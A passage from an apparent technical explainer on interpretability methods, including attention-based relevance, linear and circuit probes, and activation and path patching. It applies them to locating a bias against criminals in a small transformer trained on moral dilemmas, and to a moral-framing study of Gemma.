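The identity matrix $I$ represents what each token keeps of its own hidden state. A character can therefore influence [CLS] directly in layer 1, directly in layer 0, or in two steps through another token. The [CLS] row of $C$ has one score for each token. An older method, rollout, uses the plain attention weights instead of $G$, and Chefer and colleagues point out that it produces the same map whichever answer is being explained. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, the gradient-based method did better than attention alone on image and text classification.

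Goel and colleagues simplified the method by using the attention weights themselves in place of $R$. What remains is attention times gradient. For the weight $a_j$ that [CLS] puts on token $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \nabla_{o} f \cdot (x_j W_V W_O)$$

where $o$ is the head's output and $f$ the model's score. This handles both imaginary heads correctly. The tracking head gets zero, because its output has no effect on $f$. The constant head gets a nonzero gradient when a criminal is present, and if that gradient is positive the method assigns relevance to the Criminal token.

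The study's one example sets three men against three criminals. Goel and colleagues scale the 46 token scores to sum to 1, so an even distribution would give each token 1/46, or about 0.022.

| Token | In the dilemma? | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | yes | 0.27 |
| CrossingSignal, Intervention | context | 0.04 each |
| Female doctor, male doctor | no | 0.03 each |
| Man, on either side | on one side only | 0.01 each |

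The Criminal token has twelve times the even share, which fits the strong treatment effect for criminals. The other scores are harder to explain. Two doctors who are not in the dilemma score higher than three men who are. The scores in the table add up to 0.43, so more than half of the relevance lies on other tokens, nearly all of them for absent characters. Goel and colleagues describe the doctors as "secondary support" for the decision. An absent doctor could matter, since a count of zero is also information, but scores of 0.03 and 0.01 could also be background that the method would produce for any dilemma. Scoring three men against three women the same way and comparing the results would show how much of each score is specific to the criminals.

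The direction of the effect is also unclear. The score $f$ measures the preference for outcome 1, and the method keeps only what raises it. Goel and colleagues describe the 0.27 as evidence in favour of team 1, which is the criminals' team, judging by the order in which they list the groups. A criminal should count against that team. The mismatch is probably because they also run the dilemma with the teams swapped and average the results, which mixes evidence for the men into the same number.

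The relevance scores identify tokens rather than layers, because the method multiplies the layers together. Comparing $G_0$ and $G_1$ before multiplying them would give a layer map that accounts for what heads copy, but the study does not include one.

### Whether attention explains a decision

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output well before anyone applied it to moral biases. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent models that combine the words of a text using one set of attention weights before answering. They reasoned that if attention explained the answers, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the answer. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and around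 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review the model attended to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found very different weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction of 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights didn't come from an actual model. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, while in a real network one trained mechanism computes the weights for all texts. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although attention was harder to manipulate this way. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum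 of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the imitating models. So the original attention had captured real information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also introduced two controls that would suit the moral model. The first was to train with equal attention on every word. This lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second was to train the same model from eight random starting points. Attention stayed fairly stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes in a set of medical records.

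Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually did. Their defence of attention is strongest for plausible explanations, and they warn against treating attention as the one true account of a decision. Locating a bias requires a faithful explanation, because an engineer who alters the wrong head will not remove the bias. Jain and Wallace and their critics studied which words matter in a network with a single attention layer. Using the importance score to compare heads and layers also requires assuming that a head with more informative attention has more influence on the answer.

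One of the 2019 results suggests that attention may be a better guide in layer 0 than in layer 1. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes information between words, so attention to a word's position isn't attention to that word alone. In the moral model, layer 0 attends to embeddings that each describe one character, while layer 1 attends to hidden states that may already contain information from other tokens. High attention to the cat's position in layer 1 may therefore not be attention to the cat, which makes the species result harder to interpret than the legality result.

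Later work has mostly treated attention as a useful but unreliable clue. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that large weights predict influence only noisily, and that gradients often predict it better. The most detailed recent measurements come from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who split a token's contribution to an attention layer's output $o$ into three factors:

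$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$ is what the head would copy from token $j$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, attention weights alone explained 5.5 percent of the variance in contributions. Much of the discrepancy comes from the first token of a text, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the figure was 45 percent, and attention together with the direction of the copied vector explained 83 percent. Cunningham and Muça Cirone then removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. Raw attention was the worst predictor of which removals would do damage. The formula also applies to the moral model, since it follows from how attention adds vectors, but the percentages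 may not, because all four models are text generators, much larger and different in design. A large contribution to a layer's output may also not affect the decision if later components do not use it.

Another option is to keep the form of the importance score but replace its weak parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies two numbers for each head and token: the attention weight times the length of the vector it applies to, and the change in the answer's probability when the researchers copy the head's output from one run into another. The second number replaces the correlation with a measured effect, so a head with no influence scores zero however closely its attention follows the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes doubts about attention as the reason researchers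 turned to such interventions.

Goel and colleagues suggest that engineers who know the bias against criminals sits in head 1 of layer 0 could remove it by clamping that head's attention weights, or holding them at fixed values. They propose this as a remedy, not as a test of the location. Clamping the weights at their usual values would change nothing if the head resembled the constant one, whose weights are already fixed, or the tracking one, because the model ignores what that head copies. The treatment effect of −0.10 for criminals would shrink only if the bias depends on the head's varying attention, and they do not report whether clamping shrinks it.

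## Reading a moral score from neurons

The importance score leaves out the MLP blocks, so Goel and colleagues used circuit probing to examine them. They searched for neurons whose output indicates which side the model values more, removed those neurons, and counted how many decisions changed. Circuit probing builds on a simpler tool, the linear probe, and is meant to correct its main weakness.

### Linear probes and control tasks

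A linear probe reads a label from a hidden state using nothing more than weighted sums. For a label with two values, such as whether the criminal stands on the left or the right, it computes

$$P(\text{left}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. The probe can only measure how far $h$ extends along one direction. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own, so it can combine several pieces of information before it answers.

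A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the hidden state contains or what the probe has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to tell these apart. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have recognised the word and memorised its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

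| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, and it does almost as well on random tags. Even the linear probe memorised enough words to get most of the random tags right.

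Selectivity also changes which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. Even on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, a probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy. So a small difference in probe accuracy between two layers is poor evidence of where a model computes something.

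The moral model needs a control of this kind too. Suppose attention gives its [CLS] token the number of characters of each type on each side. A linear probe could then read any weighted sum of those numbers, including one in which criminals are worth more than children. A suitable control would shuffle the model's character weights among the 23 types and train a second probe to predict the shuffled score. If both probes did equally well, the hidden state would contain the information needed to compute a moral score, but might not contain the score itself.

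### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a small network trained for a single task may not use everything that a probe can find in it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. The models had two layers, one head per layer and, at the largest width, about 135,000 parameters. Probes could partly read how deeply each bracket was nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not lower accuracy. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

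When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the second layer instead, they found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes. Calling a direction "unused" therefore means only that it is unused where the researcher intervened.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, object tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same tokens, but the tokens no longer affected the answer, apparently because attention had stopped carrying their information to the [CLS] token.

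A probe can succeed at every layer and so give no clue to where the computation happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports this in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe on the full hidden state was saturated at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. Inspecting the probe's weights does not solve the problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into separate features and tested the effect of removing some of them from the model. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time. Removing the features that most closely matched the probe's direction changed it only about a third as often.

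### How circuit probing works

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) set out to build a probe that could not itself perform the computation it was looking for in the model. Their method adds no new classifier weights while it searches and only selects which of the model's neurons to keep.

The researcher freezes the model, picks one block, and names a variable that the block might compute. Each neuron $u$ in the block gets a switch $m_u$, which is 1 or 0. Apart from constant terms, an MLP block then adds

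$$v = \sum_u m_u\, n_u\, w_u$$

to the hidden state, where $n_u$ is the neuron's activation and $w_u$ its output vector, as before. Training looks for switch settings that make $v$ point in similar directions for inputs with the same label and in different directions otherwise. For a batch of $b$ inputs with labels $y_i$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_i \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_j)}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{\cos(v_i, v_k)}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

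The fraction grows when the inputs closest to a given input share its label. The last term imposes a small penalty $\lambda$ for every neuron that stays on, so a neuron is kept only if it improves the grouping.

Gradient-based training cannot handle switches that jump between 0 and 1. The method therefore replaces each switch with $\sigma(\beta s_u)$, adjusts $s_u$, and raises $\beta$ in steps to 200. A neuron with $s_u = 0.05$ is just over half on when $\beta$ is 1 and effectively fully on when $\beta$ is 200.

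The researcher then runs two tests. In the first, the researcher picks one output vector at random for each label and gives every new input the label of the nearest vector. High accuracy means the selected neurons separate the labels clearly. In the second, the researcher reverses the switches, which removes the selected neurons and restores all the others, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In their language-model experiments, Lepori and colleagues also removed random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit for comparison.

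Circuit probing was validated on tasks where the variables a solution could use were known. One task was to compute the remainder of $a^2 - b^2$ after division by 113. A network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. Circuit probing recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ from the attention block with 99 percent accuracy, but $a+b$ and $a-b$ with only 1 percent. Removing the circuit for $a^2$ reduced the network's accuracy from 100 to 0.8 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among 113 answers. The search returned no neurons for $a+b$ or $a-b$.

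Ordinary probes identified the same algorithm, so this experiment doesn't show that circuit probing is better, but another one does. Lepori and colleagues trained a network to compute $a^2 + b$, which never requires $b^2$. Linear probes still read $b^2$ with 100 percent accuracy, because $b^2$ can be looked up from $b$. Circuit probing reached 54.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. Chance is 50 percent because two different numbers share each square (2 and 111 both give 4) and the nearest-neighbour test was given only one of them.

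Removing the neurons selected for $b^2$ also destroyed the network's performance, even though those neurons did not compute $b^2$. A large effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that neurons compute a variable unless they also separate its labels. Lepori and colleagues also warn against relying on circuit probing alone to check real systems for social bias, because the method can show that a computation exists but not that it is absent.

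### Forty-five neurons in the moral model

The method requires a label for each dilemma. Goel and colleagues first used pairwise comparisons to extract one weight per character from the trained model, with a man set to 1.0. They then added the weights on each side and used the side with the higher total as the label. For example, with invented weights of 1.5 for a pregnant woman and 0.4 for a criminal, one pregnant woman would outscore two criminals. The labels therefore describe the model's own preferences in simplified form, not the choices of human players.

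The model's decisions match these labels 92.1 percent of the time, so a sum of fixed weights reproduces most of the network's decisions. This fits the earlier evidence that weighted sums predict most human choices in this game.

Goel and colleagues trained the switches on 20,000 examples, balanced between the two labels, and applied them only at the [CLS] token. This restriction misses nothing in layer 1, because no later attention step can carry information from the other tokens to the final classifier. In layer 0, it would miss whatever the MLP block does at the character tokens before layer 1 attends to them.

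In the MLP block of layer 1, the search selected 45 of 256 neurons. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.956 with slightly soft switches and 0.951 with strict on-off switches. Removing the 45 neurons lowered agreement with the labels from 0.921 to 0.908 on 350,000 test dilemmas, while removing random sets of 45 had almost no effect.

To judge the size of the contribution, Goel and colleagues compare it with the part of the agreement that exceeds a simple baseline. Because 77.7 percent of the labels favour the left side, always answering "left" would already agree that often. The share is

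$$\frac{0.012}{0.921 - 0.777} = \frac{0.012}{0.144} \approx 8.3\%$$

The rounded accuracies differ by 0.013, but the paper reports a drop of 0.012. After the removal, the model makes about 4,200 fewer matching decisions out of 350,000.

The neurons' share of the margin depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If Goel and colleagues averaged over both orders here, as they normally do, a model that knew nothing about the characters would agree with only half the labels, and the neurons' share would be 0.012 out of 0.421, or 2.9 percent. With either baseline, more than nine tenths of the margin remains. This only weakly supports their description of the method as finding neurons that "causally implement" the moral hierarchy.

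With a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 0.951, the selected neurons match the labels better than the model's own decisions do, at 0.921. If both figures come from the same dilemmas, the neurons indicate one side and the model chooses the other in at least 3 percent of them. The training procedure selects neurons for their agreement with the additive score, so it can favour neurons that follow this score over neurons that follow the model's actual decision.

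Group size could also explain part of the accuracy. When one group is much larger, it usually has the higher total whatever the exact weights are, so neurons that only track which side has more characters would predict many labels correctly. Repeating the search with shuffled weights would mostly preserve the effect of group size and show how much the characters' identities add. The study's random sets control for the damage from removing neurons, but not for group size.

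### Why a readable score can have so little effect

A set of 45 neurons could predict the score almost perfectly yet contribute little to the decision for several reasons. One is that other neurons may do the same job. Lepori and colleagues suspected such redundancy in GPT-2 Medium, where they could read from many blocks whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but removing the circuit from any one block did little harm.

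Another explanation is that the score reaches the classifier without passing through the MLP block, which only adds its output to the hidden state. If attention has already brought enough information to the [CLS] token, the classifier can use it directly. The MLP block receives the same information, so some of its neurons will vary with the score even if their output has little effect on the classifier.

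Agreement may also understate the effect, because it changes only when a decision crosses the 50 percent line. If removing the neurons lowered the probability of saving a child from 0.80 to 0.62, the model would have lost much of its preference, but agreement would stay the same. Reporting the average change in the model's score $f$ would avoid this.

Two further tests would separate the remaining explanations. The first would run a probe on the [CLS] hidden state just before the MLP block, with shuffled weights as a control. The second would remove all 256 neurons at the [CLS] token, preferably by setting them to their average activations so that the classifier's inputs stay close to normal.

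| Score readable before the block? | Agreement without the whole block | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stays near 0.92 | The score exists earlier and reaches the classifier around the block |
| Yes | Falls sharply | The classifier relies on the block's output, and other neurons back up the 45 |
| No | Falls sharply | The block computes the score with many more than 45 neurons |
| No | Stays near 0.92 | The final classifier computes the score from other information |

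The study reports neither test. It also gives results for only one block, although Goel and colleagues describe training switches for the attention heads and both MLP blocks. Without results for the other blocks, we can't tell whether layer 0 contributes more or less than layer 1. Because the labels come from the total score, we also can't use the 45 neurons to determine whether the model handles legality and species in different places. The attention map and the circuit-probing result concern different components and quantities, so neither confirms the other.

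Another experiment by Lepori and colleagues suggests how to test the separate biases. They trained one network on two arithmetic tasks that shared one variable and each had another of their own. Removing neurons for task 1's own variable left accuracy at 3.2 percent on task 1 and 28.1 percent on task 2. Removing neurons for task 2's own variable left it at 4.8 percent on task 2 and 48 percent on task 1. Removing neurons for the shared variable reduced both tasks to about 4 percent. The separation was incomplete, and it appeared only because the researchers limited the removal to the one weight matrix in which the two circuits differed.

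For the moral model, one search could label each example by which side has the criminal, and another by which side has the animal. Covering five biases in each of four blocks (two attention, two MLP) would take only 20 searches. If the model handles legality in layer 0 and species in layer 1, removing the legality neurons from layer 0 should weaken the preference against criminals but leave the preference for humans over animals mostly intact.

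### Moral framing in Gemma before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) directly compares readable and influential information in two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a much larger open language model from Google with about four billion parameters. The base version has only learned to predict text. The other has also gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. Both have the same architecture and original training, so differences between them should come from the tuning.

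The researchers wrote three versions of each of 100 moral dilemmas set in the worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, one sympathetic to the person acting, one condemning, and one abstract. After each text, they asked the model for a moral verdict and recorded how much higher it scored "Yes" than "No" as the next word. The framing effect is this gap after the sympathetic text minus the gap after the condemning text. They also trained linear probes to tell the sympathetic versions from the condemning ones, and tested each probe on dilemmas with no version in its training data.

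| | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Framing effect on the Yes–No gap | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the effect | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive effect | 51% | 83% |
| Highest alignment with the judgment direction | 0.05 | 0.31 |

A probe would show little difference between the base and tuned models, but their answers differ greatly. After sympathetic texts, the tuned model was on average evenly balanced between yes and no, but after condemning ones it heavily favoured no. The base model's answers hardly changed. Its narrow interval implies that the effect typically varied by only about 0.6 from one dilemma to another, so the average near zero isn't the result of large effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

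The last row of the table shows whether the framing information lies along a direction that affects the answer. Konrad and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for the two framings, and took its cosine with the direction that raises "Yes" relative to "No". A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the tuned model, the cosine stayed below 0.05 through layer 22 and peaked at 0.31 in layer 25. In the base model, it averaged 0.024 across layers. Two random directions in a hidden state of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the base model shows essentially no alignment. Because the base value is so close to chance, the paper's headline figure of an alignment 8.4 times as large as in the base model is less informative than the two values themselves.

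A similar measurement could show whether the 45 neurons push in a direction to which the moral model's final classifier responds. The classifier is nonlinear and therefore has no single judgment direction, but the gradient of $f$ at the final [CLS] state would give one for each dilemma, which could be compared with what the neurons add.

Alignment alone doesn't establish influence, so Konrad and colleagues also intervened in the tuned model. They replaced the outputs of the ten attention heads that added most along the judgment direction with their averages over the dataset. This reduced the framing effect by 59 percent, from 12.18 to 5.04, so the rest must come from elsewhere. Replacing ten random heads left the effect at 12.41 on average. They chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Framing effects also appeared in all ten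 instruction-tuned models they tested, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but the size of the effect did not follow alignment. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had a peak alignment of 0.25 and an effect of only 3.60.

The probe may be detecting differences between the texts other than moral framing in a narrow sense. In one of the published examples, the sympathetic text is a first-person account by a man about to destroy most of the world, and the condemning text comes from a boy who dies in the attack. The two texts have different narrators and mention different facts, and those facts could reasonably change the verdict. Konrad and colleagues checked for some of these problems. Ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary still gave an effect of 10.78. Removing recognisable names from 40 dilemmas reduced the effect from 8.96 to 6.19. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier analysis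 of 40 dilemmas using Gemma 3 4B, the tuned model's family, found a peak probe accuracy of 80 percent after controlling for writing style. Pushing the hidden state along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 percent of the judgment gap, which again suggests that the most readable direction is not the most influential.

The base model may show no framing effect because it has only learned to continue text and does not treat "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question. Its Yes–No gap would then not depend on the content of the dilemma, including its framing. Konrad and colleagues do not report whether the base model's gap separates obviously justified acts from obviously unjustified ones. If it does, the model responds to the dilemma's content but not to its framing. Otherwise, the framing effect may have appeared because instruction tuning taught the model to give verdicts in this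 format.

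## Swapping and removing activations to find what drives a decision

Konrad and colleagues weakened a framing effect in Gemma by replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with averages. This removes all variation in those outputs, including variation unrelated to framing. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's output with its output on another input, so the researcher can choose what changes and hold the rest constant.

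### Activation patching, step by step

The method needs two inputs that form a minimal pair. By convention, the input that shows the behaviour is "clean" and the other is "corrupted", although there need be nothing wrong with it. For the bias against criminals, the clean dilemma could set three men against three criminals, and the corrupted one three men against three men. The researcher then does the following:

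1. Run the model on the clean dilemma and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted dilemma and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted dilemma again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored one, and let the model recompute everything that follows.
4. Compare the new score with the scores from the first two runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

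Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the original difference:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that recovery can also exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the score the wrong way.

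Swapping a component's activations has no effect if the component behaves identically in both runs, however important it is. A head that counts the people on each side would score zero here, because every group has three members. Replacing the three criminals with one would reveal that head instead. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore notes that the corrupted input essentially defines the task.

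### Direct and indirect effects

Patching has a counterpart in statistics called causal mediation analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. The paper illustrates the method with a drug that treats an illness but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect one through the aspirin. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and a component to the aspirin.

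In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. This change is the total effect, and patching can measure how much of it passes through a given component $M$. Write $Y(x)$ for the score on input $x$, and $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the score on $x$ when $M$'s output comes from the run on $x'$. With $a$ as the clean input and $a'$ as the corrupted one:

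$$\text{total} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

Vig and colleagues also divide each effect by the baseline $Y(a')$, because their ratios vary so much between sentences. With or without this division, the recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. A "direct" effect is one that bypasses $M$, though it may still pass through many other components.

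### Patching one path at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If patching a head in layer 0 changes the decision, the head may affect the final classifier directly, through a head in layer 1, or both. Path patching separates these possibilities. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A influences B both directly and through C. Changing A's output everywhere gives its total effect on B, while changing only the value B receives from A, and leaving C with the old one, gives the direct effect.

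*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the procedure for transformers, which takes four runs. The first two store the activations, one run per input. The third changes the sending head while freezing all other heads, and records the resulting input to the receiving component. The fourth repeats the original run with that recorded value inserted. The procedure does not freeze the MLP blocks between the two components, so an effect counts as direct if it passes through no other attention head.

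According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), path patching can show whether head A affects the answer only through component B, or affects it directly while B amplifies or dampens the effect. These two cases look the same under ordinary patching.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Each patch requires its own run, which becomes expensive when a model has thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each input and one gradient calculation:

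$$s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is a component's output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly as $h$ moves from one value to the other, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 is inactive for three men against three men, and activates only when a head's output indicates a criminal. The gradient through that neuron is close to zero in the corrupted run, so the estimate misses an effect that actual patching would reveal. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes variants that reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values.

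Researchers do not need this shortcut for the two-layer model, because its four heads and two MLP blocks take little time to patch exactly. However, the attention-times-gradient scores that Goel and colleagues computed for single tokens resemble this method. Those scores use no second input, so they estimate the effect of setting an attention weight to zero rather than replacing it with its value from another dilemma.

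### Three routes to the [CLS] token

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, write out a two-layer network so that every path has its own copy of the input:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The two layers add the functions $f_0$ and $f_1$. In a normal run, all four copies of the input are the same. To test a path, the researcher replaces only that path's copy with the other input.

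In the moral model, the [CLS] token starts out identical in every dilemma, so the path $x_0$, which skips both layers, carries no information to the decision. Only attention heads can bring any in, which leaves three routes:

| Route | Path of the information | Copy in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Character embedding → layer-0 attention → [CLS] | $x_1$ |
| Late | Character embedding → layer-1 attention → [CLS] | $x_2$ |
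| Two-step | Character embedding → layer 0, which changes a character token → layer-1 attention → [CLS] | $x_3$ |

The routes can also interact, because the information [CLS] collects in layer 0 becomes part of its query in layer 1 and can change which tokens it attends to there.

After layer 0, the state of the network consists of the [CLS] hidden state $h$ and the hidden states $T$ of the 46 character tokens. The final score depends on nothing else, so $f = F(h, T)$. The claim that legality is computed in layer 0 can then mean one of three things, from strongest to weakest:

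- **Layer 0 completes the computation.** Patching $h$ restores the preference even if everything layer 1 adds to [CLS] keeps its value from the corrupted run.
- **Layer 0 delivers the information.** Patching $h$ restores the preference, but only because components in layer 1 respond to the change.
- **Layer 0 prepares the information.** It changes the character tokens, and layer 1 carries the result to [CLS] by the two-step route.

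If the preference depends entirely on the late route, the claim is false in all three senses. Goel and colleagues write that the model identifies criminals early and carries that judgment forward, which could fit any of the three senses.

### Three men against three criminals

Replacing three criminals on side 1 with three men keeps the total number of people the same and changes only two of the 46 input tokens. The Criminal token's count drops from 3 to 0, and the Man token's rises from 0 to 3.

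**All scores in this example are invented.** Suppose the model scores three men against three men at $f = 0.2$, a slight preference for side 1 regardless of who stands there. If three criminals replace the men on side 1, the score is −1.8, so the total effect is −2.0. The researcher can build two mixed runs by taking $h$ from one dilemma and $T$ from the other. The table lists the scores that four possible mechanisms would produce.

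| [CLS] state from | Character tokens from | Early route only | Layer-1 attention only | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Criminals | Men | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Men | Criminals | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Criminals | Criminals | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. For instance, scores of −0.6 and −1.0 in the mixed runs would mean 40 percent recovery from the [CLS] state and 60 percent from the character tokens.

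The "early route only" pattern would confirm that layer 0 delivers the information. To test whether layer 0 also computes the preference, the researcher repeats the run with the criminals' [CLS] state and the men's tokens, but holds layer 1's additions to [CLS] at their values from the men-only run. If the score stays at −1.8, layer 0 computed the preference by itself. If it returns to 0.2, layer 0 supplied only facts such as "three criminals on side 1", and layer 1 turned them into a preference.

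The "layer-1 attention only" pattern would refute both of these versions, but layer 0 might still have prepared the information. After layer 0, each character token's state is its embedding plus whatever layer 0 added. The researcher can patch these two parts separately, leaving [CLS] in its men-only state. If combining the men's embeddings with the criminals' layer-0 additions restores the preference, the two-step route carries it. If combining the criminals' embeddings with the men's additions restores it, layer 0 was unnecessary. These combinations may not occur in any real dilemma, so the results should be interpreted with some caution. The researcher can also check the 44 tokens whose embeddings are the same in both dilemmas, since any difference that layer 1 picks up from them must have come through layer 0.

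Goel and colleagues claim more specifically that head 1 of layer 0 specialises in legality. Suppose patching this head's output at [CLS] moves the score from 0.2 to −1.5, and patching head 0 moves it to 0.0. These recoveries of 85 and 10 percent would support the claim. If the results were reversed, they would have identified the right layer but the wrong head.

A successful patch on the MLP block of layer 0 would be harder to interpret. The block's stored output reflects the heads' output in the clean run, so patching it in can restore the preference even if the heads did the essential computation. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes between where information takes effect and which parameters produce it.

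The researcher can also split head 1's output into its attention weights and the vectors those weights apply to. Vig and colleagues patched attention weights alone in their pronoun experiments. If patching the weights alone had no effect in the moral model but patching the vectors restored the preference, head 1 would matter for legality because of its vectors rather than its attention pattern, and the importance score would have identified the right head for the wrong reason.

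The published study reports no patching of attention heads. Patching them would take about a dozen runs per pair, with the two groups in both orders, and could be repeated on thousands of pairs with other characters present. Replacing the three criminals with three cats would test the claim about species, which predicts that most of the recovery comes from the character tokens. If both predictions held in the same trained model, they would be much better evidence for a division of labour than the attention map is.

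### Which run receives the copy

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. When the whole network state is copied, one set of mixed runs covers both tests. For example, copying the men's [CLS] state into the criminals run is the same as copying the criminals' character tokens into the men-only run. A single head needs a separate test in each direction.

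Restoring a head and corrupting it can give different results. If a decision needs both of two heads, restoring only one does not recover the preference, but corrupting only one destroys it. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the preference and corrupting one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases, copying any single component flips a decision but removing any single component does not.

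In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues derive the difference between the two directions from the same four runs:

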